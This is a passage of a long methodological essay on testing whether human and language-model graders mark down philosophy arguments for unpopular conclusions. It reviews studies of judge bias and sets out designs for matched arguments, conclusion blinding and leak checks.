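Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, studied longer texts on about 900 questions that divide people. For several of the question sets, the researchers had records of people's answers and kept only questions on which no more than 70 per cent of people agreed. Some of the questions resemble standard problems in moral philosophy. In one, a virus will paralyse four patients unless doctors take bone marrow from a fifth, whom the procedure would paralyse. Others ask whether there are parallel universes or whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

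The researchers used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model wrote up to 100 words in support of each side, and another copy of the same model judged the two texts, either by comparing them, with a tie allowed, or by scoring each separately from 0 to 10. The researchers also asked each model the question directly and let it choose a neutral answer.

Models that were often neutral when they answered a question directly were much more likely to choose a side when they compared two texts. The results were less uniform when the models scored each text separately, as a department would when marking essays one at a time. They gave fewer equal scores on controversial and subjective questions than their direct answers would suggest, but on moral dilemmas the pattern varied from model to model.

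A judge's preference for one side is weak evidence that it marks down arguments for their conclusions. A model may have written a better case for that side, which a fair judge should prefer. Radharapu and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found that the judges prioritized reasoning and presentation over stance, and often declared a tie when both sides were well argued.

In moral dilemmas, the judges often used utilitarian reasoning, such as favouring whatever saved more lives. A utilitarian essay might therefore score higher than an equally good essay defending one patient's rights. The judges also promoted vegetarianism on health and environmental grounds, although vegetarians are a minority in most countries. Because a model may favour conclusions that are unpopular with people, a tester has to find out which conclusions the model itself rejects.

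In a side experiment, GPT-4o gave very low scores to one-word answers such as "Yes" or "Disagree", but the models in the ConvinceQA study often gave high scores to one-sentence assertions. The criteria may explain the difference, because Radharapu and colleagues had answers graded on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, and a one-word answer lacks depth. Alternatively, models may give unearned marks mainly to claims they are confident about, which would make the problem smaller on disputed questions. Neither study shows which explanation is right.

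### When the model knows who wrote the text

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, *Science Advances*, November 2025) seems to contradict the ConvinceQA results. The researchers had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics, then had the same models rate how far they agreed with each statement. They sometimes gave the models no information about the author and sometimes attributed the statement to a particular model or to a person, such as "a person from China".

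When the models had no information about the author, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of writer and rater. The University of Zurich's news article about the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, says the models gave biased judgements only when they had information about the source.

Information about the author sometimes changed a model's rating greatly. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was described as "a person", and at 0 per cent when the author was "a person from China". Its reasoning was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. On topics in international politics, attributing statements to a Chinese person lowered average agreement by about 24 points for DeepSeek's model, about 14 for Grok 2 and less than 3 for OpenAI's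 o3-mini.

These findings do not conflict with those of Zahraei and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Germani and Spitale asked models whether they agreed with a statement. A grader can disagree with an argument and still think it excellent, so these ratings cannot show whether disagreement lowers a mark for quality. The models also had little to disagree with, because they had written the statements themselves and mostly agreed with one another. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek's agreement with Grok 2's statements averaged only 56 per cent, even when no author was named.

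The high agreement is concerning because if models from different companies have similar opinions, they may penalise the same conclusions, and averaging their marks would not remove the penalty. The university's article suggests checking a result with a second model, but that works only for biases the two models do not share.

Information about the source can also affect judgments of quality. *The Silent Judge* describes an experiment in which two models compared responses labelled as the work of an expert, a human, a language model or an unknown source. The models favoured responses with these labels in that order, but almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their verdicts. This problem is easier to fix than a penalty for an argument's conclusion, because a department can remove a student's name without changing the argument.

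### Faulty reasoning with a right answer

A grader can also be unfair by marking bad arguments too generously when it accepts their conclusions. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found this error in models marking mathematics. The researchers took correct solutions and spoiled the reasoning but kept the right answer. Some had their steps in random order or lacked an essential step. Others were circular or relied on information the researchers had deleted from the question.

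Nine models saw instructions and six marked examples, then marked the solutions from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for flawless work. Any mark below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. The same models could solve at least 94.7 per cent of the original problems. Yet OpenAI's o1 detected only 25.2 per cent of the flawed solutions and GPT-5 only 51.6 per cent. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 83.4 per cent.

In one of the problems, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The spoiled solution justifies the answer, 20, with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and other invented laws. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, dismissing the laws as unnecessary and crediting the student with reasoning equivalent to an equation that the student never wrote. Sun and colleagues call this a forced rationalisation. Astra's reading has some merit, since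 the student did write that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60. But philosophy graders are also tempted to credit students with unwritten reasoning by supplying missing premises, and a model might read an essay this generously only when it agrees with the conclusion.

To test whether the right answer was responsible, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added one to each final answer. The models then rejected between 50 and 87 per cent of them. The reasoning steps hadn't changed, so the right answer had clearly helped the solutions pass. But the wrong answer is itself a mistake, and a model may reject a solution because of it without noticing the original flaw.

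The researchers also gave the task to 195 people, who detected 74.5 per cent of the flawed solutions, only about six points below their success rate at solving problems. Most of the models did worse, though the people worked only on the easier problems. People were close to chance at detecting a missing step, and the models did poorly at this too. Missing steps are the most relevant flaw for philosophy, because nearly every essay leaves some out.

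The experiment shows that models can be too lenient with bad arguments for conclusions they accept, but it could not test whether they are too harsh on good arguments for conclusions they reject. In mathematics, correct reasoning from the information in the question cannot lead to a wrong answer, so there were no well-reasoned solutions with wrong answers for the models to mark down.

### Newer and larger models

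Most of the models in the ConvinceQA study are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and several date from 2024. Larger models did not do consistently better. On one-sentence harmful claims, the gap was 1.05 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.51 for the 32-billion-parameter version. The two sizes of Gemma-2 had almost the same gap, and the much larger DeepSeek v3.2 had one of the widest.

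In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find other biases in model judges, such as a preference for new or unusual information. They found 48 biases in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in one with 7 billion and 19 in one with 14 billion. But when they added features that appeal to such biases to the wrong answers in a test, the error rate rose by 10.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 4.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They did not test whether a judge disagreed with a conclusion.

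Newer models may be fairer. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 detected more than three times as many flawed solutions as o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. They suggest that some developers may already have found ways to improve how models evaluate reasoning. But theirs is the only one of these studies to include current frontier models, and it covers only mathematics, not arguments for unpopular philosophical conclusions. A department that wants to use such a model as a grader should first test it on philosophical essays.

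## Writing test arguments that differ in the popularity of the conclusion

To test whether graders penalise unpopular conclusions, a tester needs equally good arguments whose conclusions differ in popularity. When "good" means valid, four short arguments built from the same two claims nearly meet this requirement. Essays are harder to match, so the tester has to write both sides from one plan, put the same mistake in each, and have other people check that they match.

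### Measuring popularity

A conclusion can be popular with one group and unpopular with another, so the tester has to choose the group first. The best evidence of what professional philosophers believe is the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which 1,785 philosophers, 23 per cent of those invited, answered between 50 and 100 multiple-choice questions. For some conclusions that a student might defend, the table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each one and the percentage who favoured the main alternative.

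| Conclusion | For (%) | Main alternative | For (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some particles are conscious | 2 | No particles are conscious | 89 |
| Scepticism about the external world | 5 | Non-sceptical realism | 80 |
| There is no free will | 11 | There is free will | 78 |
| Abortion in the first three months is impermissible | 13 | It is permissible | 82 |
| Capital punishment is permissible | 18 | It is impermissible | 75 |
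| A person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy | 28 | The person would die | 54 |
| Take one box in Newcomb's problem | 31 | Take both boxes | 39 |
| Eating meat is wrong | 45 | Eating meat is permissible | 48 |

The last two conclusions would be poor choices for a test on philosophers. Nearly half of them think that eating meat is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, you choose whether to take one box or two after a reliable predictor has decided what to put in them. Only 31 per cent of philosophers favoured one box, but two boxes had no majority either, because 30 per cent gave some other answer. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, the 48 decision theorists were more united, with 73 per cent favouring two boxes and 21 per cent favouring one. The conclusion that you should take one box is therefore unpopular among decision theorists, but not among philosophers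 in general.

About 80 per cent of the respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers, so the figures are a weaker guide to departments with other traditions. The age of the figures matters less, because the largest change for any answer in comparable departments between the 2009 and 2020 surveys was 7.5 points.

Teaching assistants and other lay graders need a separate rating of how popular each conclusion is. The tester can ask similar people who will not grade whether they accept each conclusion, reject it or are unsure. The tester also needs each grader's own credence, the probability that the grader assigns to the conclusion. Asking for it just before grading hints at the purpose of the test, and if the tester asks afterwards, the essay may have changed the answer. A questionnaire a few weeks before grading, with many unrelated claims mixed in, reduces both problems.

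A tester can ask a model judge in a separate conversation whether it accepts a conclusion, as Bertolazzi and colleagues did when they had each model classify the conclusions of their syllogisms as true or false. On disputed questions, Radharapu and colleagues found that GPT-4o often picked a side when the prompt did not mention a neutral answer, and that models were more inclined to stay neutral when it did. For these questions, a tester should therefore try both kinds of prompt and also ask about the opposite claim.

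Some models refuse to answer when asked for their opinions. In an example from Zahraei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini would not say whether atheists or Jews are more moral, so the researchers inferred its preference from how persuasive it rated one-sentence claims about each group. That method would be circular in a test of whether a model's opinions affect the scores it gives, because it uses those scores to measure the opinions.

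### Unpopular, disbelieved and offensive conclusions

A grader may believe a conclusion that is unpopular in their department. In the 2020 survey, 67 per cent of philosophers favoured atheism and 19 per cent theism, so a theist marking an essay arguing that God exists will usually be reading an unpopular conclusion that they accept. Offence is different again, because a grader might be half persuaded that having children is wrong and still dislike reading an argument for that view.

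A grader who disbelieves a conclusion may let doubts about its truth affect the marks for clarity, whereas one who thinks it unpopular may be following the majority. A department that confused the two would reach the wrong explanation. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) catalogues biases in model judges, including a "bandwagon effect", in which the presence of majority opinions sways the judge.

The tester should therefore collect three ratings from each grader: how probable the conclusion is, what share of colleagues accept it, and how objectionable it would be for a student to defend it. The guess about colleagues is useful even where a survey gives the true figure, because graders can only follow the majority they think exists. In the 2009 PhilPapers Metasurvey, 727 people predicted the results of the main survey. Bourget and Chalmers (2014) report that philosophers' beliefs about their colleagues'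 views were quite inaccurate.

The ratings help only if the test includes conclusions that have one rated property but not another, such as unpopular but inoffensive ones. If every unpopular conclusion in the test is also offensive, no later analysis can show which property led graders to deduct marks.

### Four arguments about populations

Population ethics asks how to compare populations that differ in size and in how well people's lives go. Two of its claims are enough for a full set of test arguments:

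- **T:** Total welfare makes a population better. In other words, of any two populations, the one with more total welfare is better.
- **R:** A vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller population of excellent lives.

T implies R. If 1,000 people have lives worth 90 units of welfare each, their total is 90,000. If 100,000 people have lives worth one unit each, their total is 100,000, so the second population is better according to T. The philosopher Derek Parfit called R the Repugnant Conclusion.

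However, R does not imply T. Someone who accepts R could also care about equality, and so deny that the population with more total welfare is always better.

| Kind | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, unpopular | If total welfare makes a population better, a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. | Total welfare makes a population better. | So a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. |
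| Invalid, unpopular | If a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives, total welfare makes a population better. | Total welfare makes a population better. | So a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. |
| Valid, popular | If total welfare makes a population better, a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. | A vast population of lives barely worth living cannot be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. | So total welfare does not make a population better. |
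| Invalid, popular | If a vast population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one of excellent lives, total welfare makes a population better. | A vast population of lives barely worth living cannot be better than a smaller one of excellent lives. | So total welfare does not make a population better. |

All four arguments have the same subject and nearly the same words, and each has one "if" premise. The two valid arguments share their first premise, and so do the two invalid ones. "If R then T" is less plausible than "if T then R", but this affects the popular and unpopular arguments equally.

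The second premise is a problem because both unpopular arguments use T, while both popular ones use the denial of R, which is likely to seem more plausible. A grader who is certain that T implies R and gives R a probability of 0.05 cannot consistently give T more than 0.05, but must give the denial of R 0.95. Rewording won't help, because the popular arguments conclude that T is false, and the more popular that conclusion is, the less plausible T will seem as a premise. The set can therefore test marks for validity, with graders told to assume the premises, but not marks for the truth of the premises, because those marks may properly differ.

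The valid arguments also differ in difficulty. People generally find it easier to reason from "if T then R" and T to R than from "if T then R" and "not R" to "not T". In this set the unpopular conclusion gets the easier pattern, which could hide a penalty. A set about free will reverses this:

- If people sometimes deserve blame, they have free will. People sometimes deserve blame. So they have free will.
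- If people sometimes deserve blame, they have free will. Nobody has free will. So nobody ever deserves blame.

Here the unpopular conclusion comes from the harder pattern. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of set would balance the difficulty.

The tester must also check that the conclusions are as popular or unpopular with graders as intended. The 2020 survey did not ask about T or R. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants and found that people preferred populations with more total welfare but also those with higher average welfare. When prompted to reflect, they gave more weight to the total. The paper also describes a 2017 study by the economist Dean Spears, in which only 46 per cent of people thought that a larger population of excellent lives was better than a smaller one, as T implies. When the lives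 were merely good, 35 per cent thought so.

So lay graders might accept or reject T depending on how the tester words it. Reinstein, summarising two expert evaluations of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues, called the experiments a strong start but wanted more work before drawing confident conclusions about what people in general think. If a group rejects R but accepts T, then R and the denial of T are both unpopular with that group, so the tester cannot use this set with them.

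A longer argument can support R from premises that more graders would accept. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal proofs show that anyone who avoids R must reject at least one highly plausible principle. One such argument starts with 100 people whose lives are worth 100 units each:

1. Raise those 100 people to 101 and add 10,000 people with lives worth one unit. Everyone who already existed is better off and the new lives are worth living, so the population is better.
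2. Now give all 10,100 people lives worth two units. The total rises from 20,100 to 20,200, the average rises too, and everyone is equal, so the population is better again.
3. If the third population is better than the second and the second is better than the first, the third is better than the first.

The third population consists entirely of lives barely worth living, so R follows. This argument is a fairer test of how graders treat a good argument for an unpopular conclusion, but it has no matching argument for a popular one. Reversing it would mean denying R and concluding that one of the plausible principles is false, and that conclusion would also be unpopular. The tester would have to compare it with an argument on another subject.

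### Essays from one plan

For essays, a tester can write a single plan and use it for two essays that argue for opposite conclusions. Whether a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital copy is a convenient question, because a small majority of philosophers think the person would die and few people find either answer offensive.

The essay for survival could describe a surgeon who replaces a patient's brain cells with chips, one at a time. The patient survives each replacement, so changing the material does not end a person's life, even if all of it changes at once. The opposing essay could describe a scanner that makes a digital copy of a patient without harming the patient. The patient is plainly not the copy, so an exact copy of someone is not that person, and destroying the original brain would not change this. Both essays draw a principle from a case and apply it to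 the question. Each should then answer the same number of objections, of similar strength and at similar length.

When Radharapu and colleagues had models write short texts for both sides, they set a 100-word limit because model judges may favour longer texts. They used another copy of the model as a critic to stop either text conceding to the other side, and they alternated which side came first. A tester who uses a model to draft essays needs a further check on how well each side is argued, because *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. An essay could therefore lose marks because the model argued it less well, rather than because of its conclusion.

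Researchers can test whether graders punish the same mistake equally by planting it in essays for opposite conclusions. Both essays about brain copying, for example, could confuse being exactly alike with being one individual, since "same" can mean either. The essay for survival could argue that the person survives because the copy will have the same memories and character, and a person survives if the same person exists tomorrow. The other could argue that the person dies because the copy will not be made of the same material, and a person survives only if the same person exists tomorrow.

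The tester can measure how serious a flaw is by having a separate panel mark an essay with and without it, on a question that divides the group evenly. Philosophers are nearly evenly split on whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys them and builds an exact copy from new matter, with 35 per cent thinking the person would survive and 40 per cent thinking they would die. The essays about brain copying need only small changes to fit this case. If the double meaning of "same" lowers a teletransporter essay's mark by eight points out of 100, it should lower the mark of each brain-copying essay by about eight. The tester can also use the teletransporter essays as a neutral comparison, which the 1983 syllogism experiments lacked, to help determine whether graders mark unpopular conclusions down or popular ones up.

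Graders should see both clean and flawed essays, but no grader should see both versions of the same essay. It also helps to vary the size of the flaws. Nearly everyone will catch a glaring mistake, and if a model misses a subtle one in both the essay with the popular conclusion and the essay with the unpopular one, the result doesn't show whether it treats them differently.

### Three ways to change a conclusion

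Negating the conclusion keeps the subject and most of the vocabulary the same. It works best for bare assertions, such as the claims about bleach that Zahraei and colleagues used. But an argument for the negated conclusion needs different reasons, and a claim and its denial may not be equally easy to defend. To defend R, a writer has to show only that some vast population could be better, while to defend its denial, a writer has to rule out every such population, whatever its size.

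A tester can keep an argument's form and change its subject, so that the reasons stay almost the same. Bertolazzi and colleagues built their syllogisms this way, and Zahraei and colleagues wrote 2,947 pairs of sentences that differed only in which social group they mentioned. For philosophy, a tester could write that dog fighting is wrong because it causes great suffering for a small gain in pleasure, and then replace "dog fighting" with "factory farming". This method suits essays best, since whole paragraphs can stay unchanged. But the new subject can make a premise less plausible. Someone might reasonably reply that factory farming also provides cheap food, which dog fighting does not.

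Graders have no existing opinions about conclusions stated in invented terms. For example, if all blickets are daxes and no daxes are wugs, then no blickets are wugs. Such arguments are a good way to measure how logical forms differ in difficulty when belief cannot help or hinder graders. They are a poor substitute for essays, because a grader cannot judge whether a premise about blickets is plausible or think of a counterexample to it.

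A tester could combine the last two methods by inventing a moral rule for an imaginary society and telling half the graders that nearly everyone there rejects it. This would separate the effect of popularity from the effect of graders' prior beliefs, though graders might not care about opinions in an imaginary society.

### Other differences between paired arguments

Matched essays can differ in ways besides their conclusions, and the effect on their grades can look like a penalty for the conclusion. *Justice or Prejudice?* lists several features that may sway model judges, including the length of a text, its position in the prompt and references to authorities. The two essays should therefore cite the same number of experts, and neither should mention how many philosophers agree with its conclusion.

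| Difference | How it could mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of premises | Graders may have fair doubts about one essay's premises. | Have raters judge each premise by itself, without the conclusion, and record premise marks separately. |
| Familiarity | A standard argument may seem clearer because graders have met it before. | Ask raters whether they know each argument, and pair arguments that are about equally well known. |
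| Length | Longer texts may seem more thorough. | Keep word counts within about 5 per cent, with the same number of reasons and objections. |
| Difficulty | Extra negations or a harder logical form can cause mistakes. | Compare raters' reading times and answers to comprehension questions, and use each form equally often for popular and unpopular conclusions. |
| Tone | The author of an unpopular essay may sound defensive or provocative. | Have raters score confidence and hostility, and use the same hedges in both essays. |
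| Refusals by models | A model may decline to mark one essay or give a warning instead of a score. | Count refusals separately instead of scoring them as zero, and report how often each side gets one. |

If a model refuses to mark the most offensive essays and the tester leaves those pairs out, the remaining pairs will be milder, and the measured penalty may be too small. The tester should report the refusal rate beside the penalty, since getting no mark also disadvantages a student.

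### Confirming that pairs match

People who take no part in the grading should rate both essays for clarity, difficulty, tone and how well the premises support the conclusion. But these raters may share the bias being tested. Suppose two essays each deserve 7 out of 10, and every rater adds half a mark to an essay they agree with and subtracts half a mark from one they disagree with. A panel with nine opponents of the unpopular conclusion and one supporter would give the unpopular essay an average of 6.6 and the popular one 7.4. A tester who trusted the panel would improve the unpopular essay until the averages matched. Graders with the same bias would then give both essays equal marks, and the test would find no penalty.

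The tester can avoid this by recruiting both supporters and opponents of the conclusion, averaging each side's ratings separately, and giving the two averages equal weight. In the example, both essays would get 7. The correction is exact only if the two sides are equally biased, so the tester should also publish each side's ratings. If a conclusion has almost no supporters, raters can judge a version of the argument in which letters replace the words that reveal the conclusion.

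Researchers can test whether a pair matches by deciding in advance how large a gap would be acceptable, such as a quarter of a mark out of 10, and recruiting enough raters to rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference does not prove that the pair matches, because a small panel could miss a large difference.

### Famous arguments

A model judge may recognise a well-known argument and repeat what philosophers have written about it instead of assessing the version it was given. The set about T and R is vulnerable to this because its valid argument with the popular conclusion is a standard objection to judging populations by their total welfare. A model could give that argument a high mark because the objection appeared many times in its training data, and philosophers would recognise it too.

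The tester can ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it knows the argument and who first proposed it. The model is less likely to recognize an argument if the tester changes its numbers, examples and vocabulary. The tester should never use a label like "the Repugnant Conclusion", because the name implies that R is wrong. A model that can't name the source may still know the argument, so planting a flaw is a useful second check. If the tester removes a necessary step from a famous argument and the model praises that step, the model is describing the original argument instead of the edited one.

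Students often write about famous arguments, so a test without them would be less realistic. A tester can include both famous and newly written arguments and report the results for each separately. If a model marks down arguments for unpopular conclusions only when the arguments are new, its fair treatment of the famous ones may depend on having learned that philosophers take them seriously.

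## Hiding the conclusion from the grader

A grader has to see an essay's conclusion to mark whether it follows from the premises, but not to mark whether the essay's account of Parfit is accurate. A tester who suspects a conclusion penalty therefore can't delete the conclusion from every essay, but can choose what to hide for each mark.

Ballantyne and Celniker argue in *No Peeking* (2024) that scientific peer reviewers should not see information irrelevant to their task unless hiding it has a serious drawback. Information is irrelevant, in their sense, if it is not good evidence for answering the question the task poses. The same information can be irrelevant at one stage of a review and relevant at the next. For example, a study's results are irrelevant to whether its methods were suitable, but a reviewer needs them to judge whether the researchers interpreted them properly.

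Telling graders to ignore the conclusion is easier than hiding it, but people are not good at ignoring what they have seen. *Bias is persistent* cites a 2006 meta-analysis, covering 8,474 people, which found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even when they had been told to disregard it.

### Marking the premises alone

In the first design, someone other than the grader lists the essay's premises and leaves out the conclusion. The grader then says how probable each premise is. Shuffling the premises and mixing in some from other essays makes it harder for the grader to guess the conclusion.

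Hiding the conclusion prevents a grader from lowering the mark for the truth of the premises only because of the conclusion they support. But it also removes a legitimate reason to doubt the premises when a valid argument has an incredible conclusion. The tester can reveal the conclusion afterwards, let the grader revise the probabilities once, and keep both sets. The first set shows how plausible the grader found the premises by themselves, and the second includes any doubt the conclusion adds.

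In a real essay, graders can often tell the conclusion from the premises. If one premise says that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a trivial benefit, and another says that factory farming does this, a grader who reads both will know the conclusion is that factory farming is wrong. The tester could give the two premises to different graders, but would then need more graders. Some premises don't reveal the conclusion. For example, a writer could use "If people sometimes deserve blame, they have free will" to argue either that people have free will or that nobody deserves blame.

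The person who lists the premises can also be unfair, for example by stating them more crudely than the student did. Two people who disagree about the conclusion should therefore agree on the list.

### Replacing words with letters

The second design shows the grader a conclusion but hides what it is about. The valid argument for the Repugnant Conclusion becomes "If A, then B. A. So B." In arguments about classes of things, invented words such as "blickets" replace the names of the classes.

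Replacing the argument's content words protects only the mark for validity. It also makes the task harder, as Wilkins found in 1928, so graders may make more mistakes, but those mistakes can't depend on whether they like the conclusion. The replacement has to be complete, since logical notation that kept words like "computer" did not reduce the content effect in the small model that Kartáč and colleagues tested.

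Real essays are hard to translate because ordinary words carry logical information. "The surgeon killed the patient, so the patient died" is valid, but "The surgeon did A to the patient, so B happened to the patient" is not. The translator has to add the premise that whoever is killed dies. An essay may need many such premises, and a translator who dislikes the conclusion may add fewer of them.

Graders also can't assess an argument that depends on its subject if its terms are replaced with letters. If an essay argues that factory farming is wrong because it resembles dog fighting, the grader has to know what the two practices are to judge how alike they are.

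### Marking in stages

In the third design, the grader sees the essay in parts and settles some marks before learning the conclusion. Forensic scientists use a similar procedure, called sequential unmasking, in which an examiner records the features of a trace from the crime scene before seeing the sample it might match. *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extends the idea to expert decisions generally, because the order in which people get information can change their decisions.

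A philosophy grader could first read only the essay's definitions and its account of other philosophers, and mark them for clarity and accuracy. The tester would collect those marks before handing over the conclusion and the rest of the argument. The conclusion could still bias the later marks, and a grader who dislikes it might deduct more from them to make up for what they could not deduct earlier.

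The tester also needs a rule for changing early marks. When the journal BMC Psychology hid results from reviewers, it sent them the full version of each paper accepted at the first stage, so they could check that the results and conclusions did not depart without justification from the question and methods. A department could let a grader change an early mark only if the grader could point to something in the later text, such as a term that changes its meaning, and could record both marks.

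The main practical difficulty is that students usually state their conclusion in the first paragraph, often because their teachers told them to. If an editor removes that statement, the essay becomes harder to follow, and the grader may blame the student.

There is also little evidence on how well staging works. *Bias is persistent* notes a lack of research on such methods in forensic psychological assessment, even though scholars recommend them. *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* makes the intuitive point that never having the biasing information is the most effective protection.

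### Dividing the marks between graders

The fourth design splits the grading among three graders. One marks validity from a version of the argument in which letters replace the content. Another marks the premises without seeing the conclusion. A third reads the whole essay and marks how clear it is and how well it replies to objections. A formula fixed in advance combines the marks.

This design protects the validity and premise marks as the first two do, and it stops one grader from deducting marks for the same doubt under several criteria. The third grader sees everything, so belief bias can still affect the marks for clarity and objections. The department has to pay three graders for each essay, and none of them is well placed to give the student feedback on the whole argument.

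Some bad arguments can also slip between the graders. Take an essay on whether a person survives having their brain replaced by a digital copy:

- If the same person exists tomorrow, the patient survives.
- The same person will exist tomorrow, because the copy will have the patient's memories and character.
- So the patient survives.

The first grader sees "If A, then B. A. So B" and marks it valid. The second takes "the same person" to mean one individual in the first premise and an exact duplicate in the second, and therefore finds both premises plausible. The argument gets full marks for validity and plausibility, although it is valid only if the phrase means the same thing throughout. To catch this, the graders need a shared list of definitions, or a final reader who sees both the premises and the form.

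### What journals learned from hiding results

No published trial seems to have tested hiding the conclusions of philosophy essays from graders. The closest precedent is results-blind review, in which reviewers judge a study's question and methods without seeing its results. One group of reviewers in Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977) worked this way, as Button, Bal and colleagues (2016) note in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*.

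In 2015 the journal *Comparative Political Studies* piloted results-free review for a special issue. Findley, Jensen and colleagues, who edited the issue, report in *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (2016) that it attracted 19 submissions, of which 10 went to reviewers and three were accepted. Of the reviewers invited, 37 per cent declined, compared with the journal's usual 47 per cent, so hiding the results did not deter them. The editors thought the reviewers paid more attention than usual to theory and to whether the research design could test it. But the same papers did not also go through ordinary review, so the pilot cannot show that hiding the results made reviewers fairer.

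Reviewers could still see the hypothesis when the results were hidden. Some found a theory implausible from the start and thought that evidence against it would interest nobody. A philosophy grader who cannot see an essay's conclusion might react to its topic in the same way.

The pilot received no qualitative case studies. Findley and colleagues offer several possible reasons. One is the journal's reputation for statistical work, and another is that researchers develop a case study's argument and evidence together, so nobody can describe the study properly without its results. This would be a bigger problem in philosophy, where essays rarely have a separate results section. Jacobs (2019) observes that work on publication bias and its remedies has covered a limited range of research methods.

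Registered reports take the idea further by having reviewers judge a plan before the researchers carry it out. The journal commits to publishing the findings whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 per cent of the registered reports and 96 per cent of the ordinary papers.

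Tsai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports*, found a smaller gap in sport and exercise science, where the figures for all hypotheses were 54 and 79 per cent. For first hypotheses alone, they were 70 and 86 per cent, but the sample had only ten registered reports and the difference was not statistically significant.

These gaps do not measure reviewers' bias, because researchers who know that a journal will publish any result have less reason to search their data for a positive one and may also choose riskier hypotheses. A student who has already written an essay cannot respond in these ways, so hiding its conclusion could change only how the grader behaves.

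In a study described in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 similar papers. On average, they rated the registered reports higher on all 19 criteria, though some differences were slight. The study did not randomly assign research to a format, so better researchers may have chosen registered reports. Its rating procedure is still a useful model for marking essays. The raters scored eight criteria after reading the introduction and methods, seven after the results, and four after the title and abstract.

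In 2016 BioMed Central announced that BMC Psychology would run the first randomised trial of results-blind review. The journal began with a feasibility study that had no comparison group. In an early report, *Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review*, Button, Clark and colleagues wrote that authors had opted in with 14 of the 50 papers submitted. The feasibility study closed in 2020. A department should not let students opt in like this, because those with unpopular conclusions would have more reason to do so, and the blinded essays would differ from the others before anyone marked them.

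### Anonymous marking

Anonymous marking, which hides the student's name, can prevent favouritism, and it stops a model judge from reacting to a named source. STM Publishing News' *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year British Ecological Society trial* reports that reviewers for the journal *Functional Ecology* were less biased when they did not know who had written a paper. But anonymous marking leaves the conclusion visible, so a grader who rejects the conclusion can still mark the essay down for it.

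Conclusion blinding needs anonymous marking, because a teacher who knows that a student campaigns for veganism can guess the conclusion of that student's essay on factory farming.

### Checking for leaks

Blinding often fails. Ballantyne and Celniker cite a review of studies in which attempts to hide authors' identities succeeded between 53 and 79 per cent of the time. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each philosophical criticism from their raters, but found that it was often obvious when a language model had written one.

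After collecting the blinded marks, and before revealing the conclusion, the tester should ask each grader to guess whether the essay defends that conclusion or its opposite. If half the essays defend each side, a grader who can't tell which side an essay defends will be right about half the time, even if they always guess the popular side. With 100 independent guesses, luck alone would produce 59 or more correct ones only about 4 per cent of the time. The tester should allow for the fact that guesses by the same grader, or about the same essay, are not fully independent.

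The score also gives a rough estimate of how many graders knew the conclusion. If those who knew always answered correctly and the rest tossed a coin:

share who knew = 2 × share who were right − 1

If 70 out of 100 graders identify the conclusion correctly, about 40 knew it and 30 guessed right. Asking graders how confident they are and which passage gave the conclusion away helps to separate the two groups and shows the editor what to fix.

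The tester should then compare the marks for popular and unpopular conclusions separately among graders who guessed the conclusion correctly and those who did not. A penalty found only among the correct guessers suggests that the essays leaked their conclusions, but it could also arise without a leak. Suppose graders who think an argument is weak assume that it defends a view they reject. Correct guesses about essays with unpopular conclusions will then come mostly from graders who gave low marks, and correct guesses about essays with popular conclusions mostly from graders who gave high ones. This will look like a conclusion penalty even if nobody knew the conclusions.

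The main analysis should therefore include all the graders, whatever they guessed. The tester can also ask other people to read the blinded essays and guess the conclusions without marking the essays, then check whether the penalty is larger for the essays whose conclusions these readers could identify.

A model judge should mark each version in a fresh conversation, with any memory feature turned off and no clues in file names. The University of Zurich's article on source bias suggests asking a model the same question with and without the source, and a laboratory can similarly ask a model to grade the same argument with and without its conclusion.

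The tester should also check whether the model can still tell what a famous argument was about after letters or invented words replace its original terms. A model may guess a topic for any argument, so the tester needs newly written arguments of the same form for comparison. An argument that starts with 100 blickets and adds 10,000 more, each worth one unit, might still be recognisable from its numbers, whereas "If A, then B" fits countless arguments. The disguise has failed if the model identifies the topic more often for famous arguments than for new ones.

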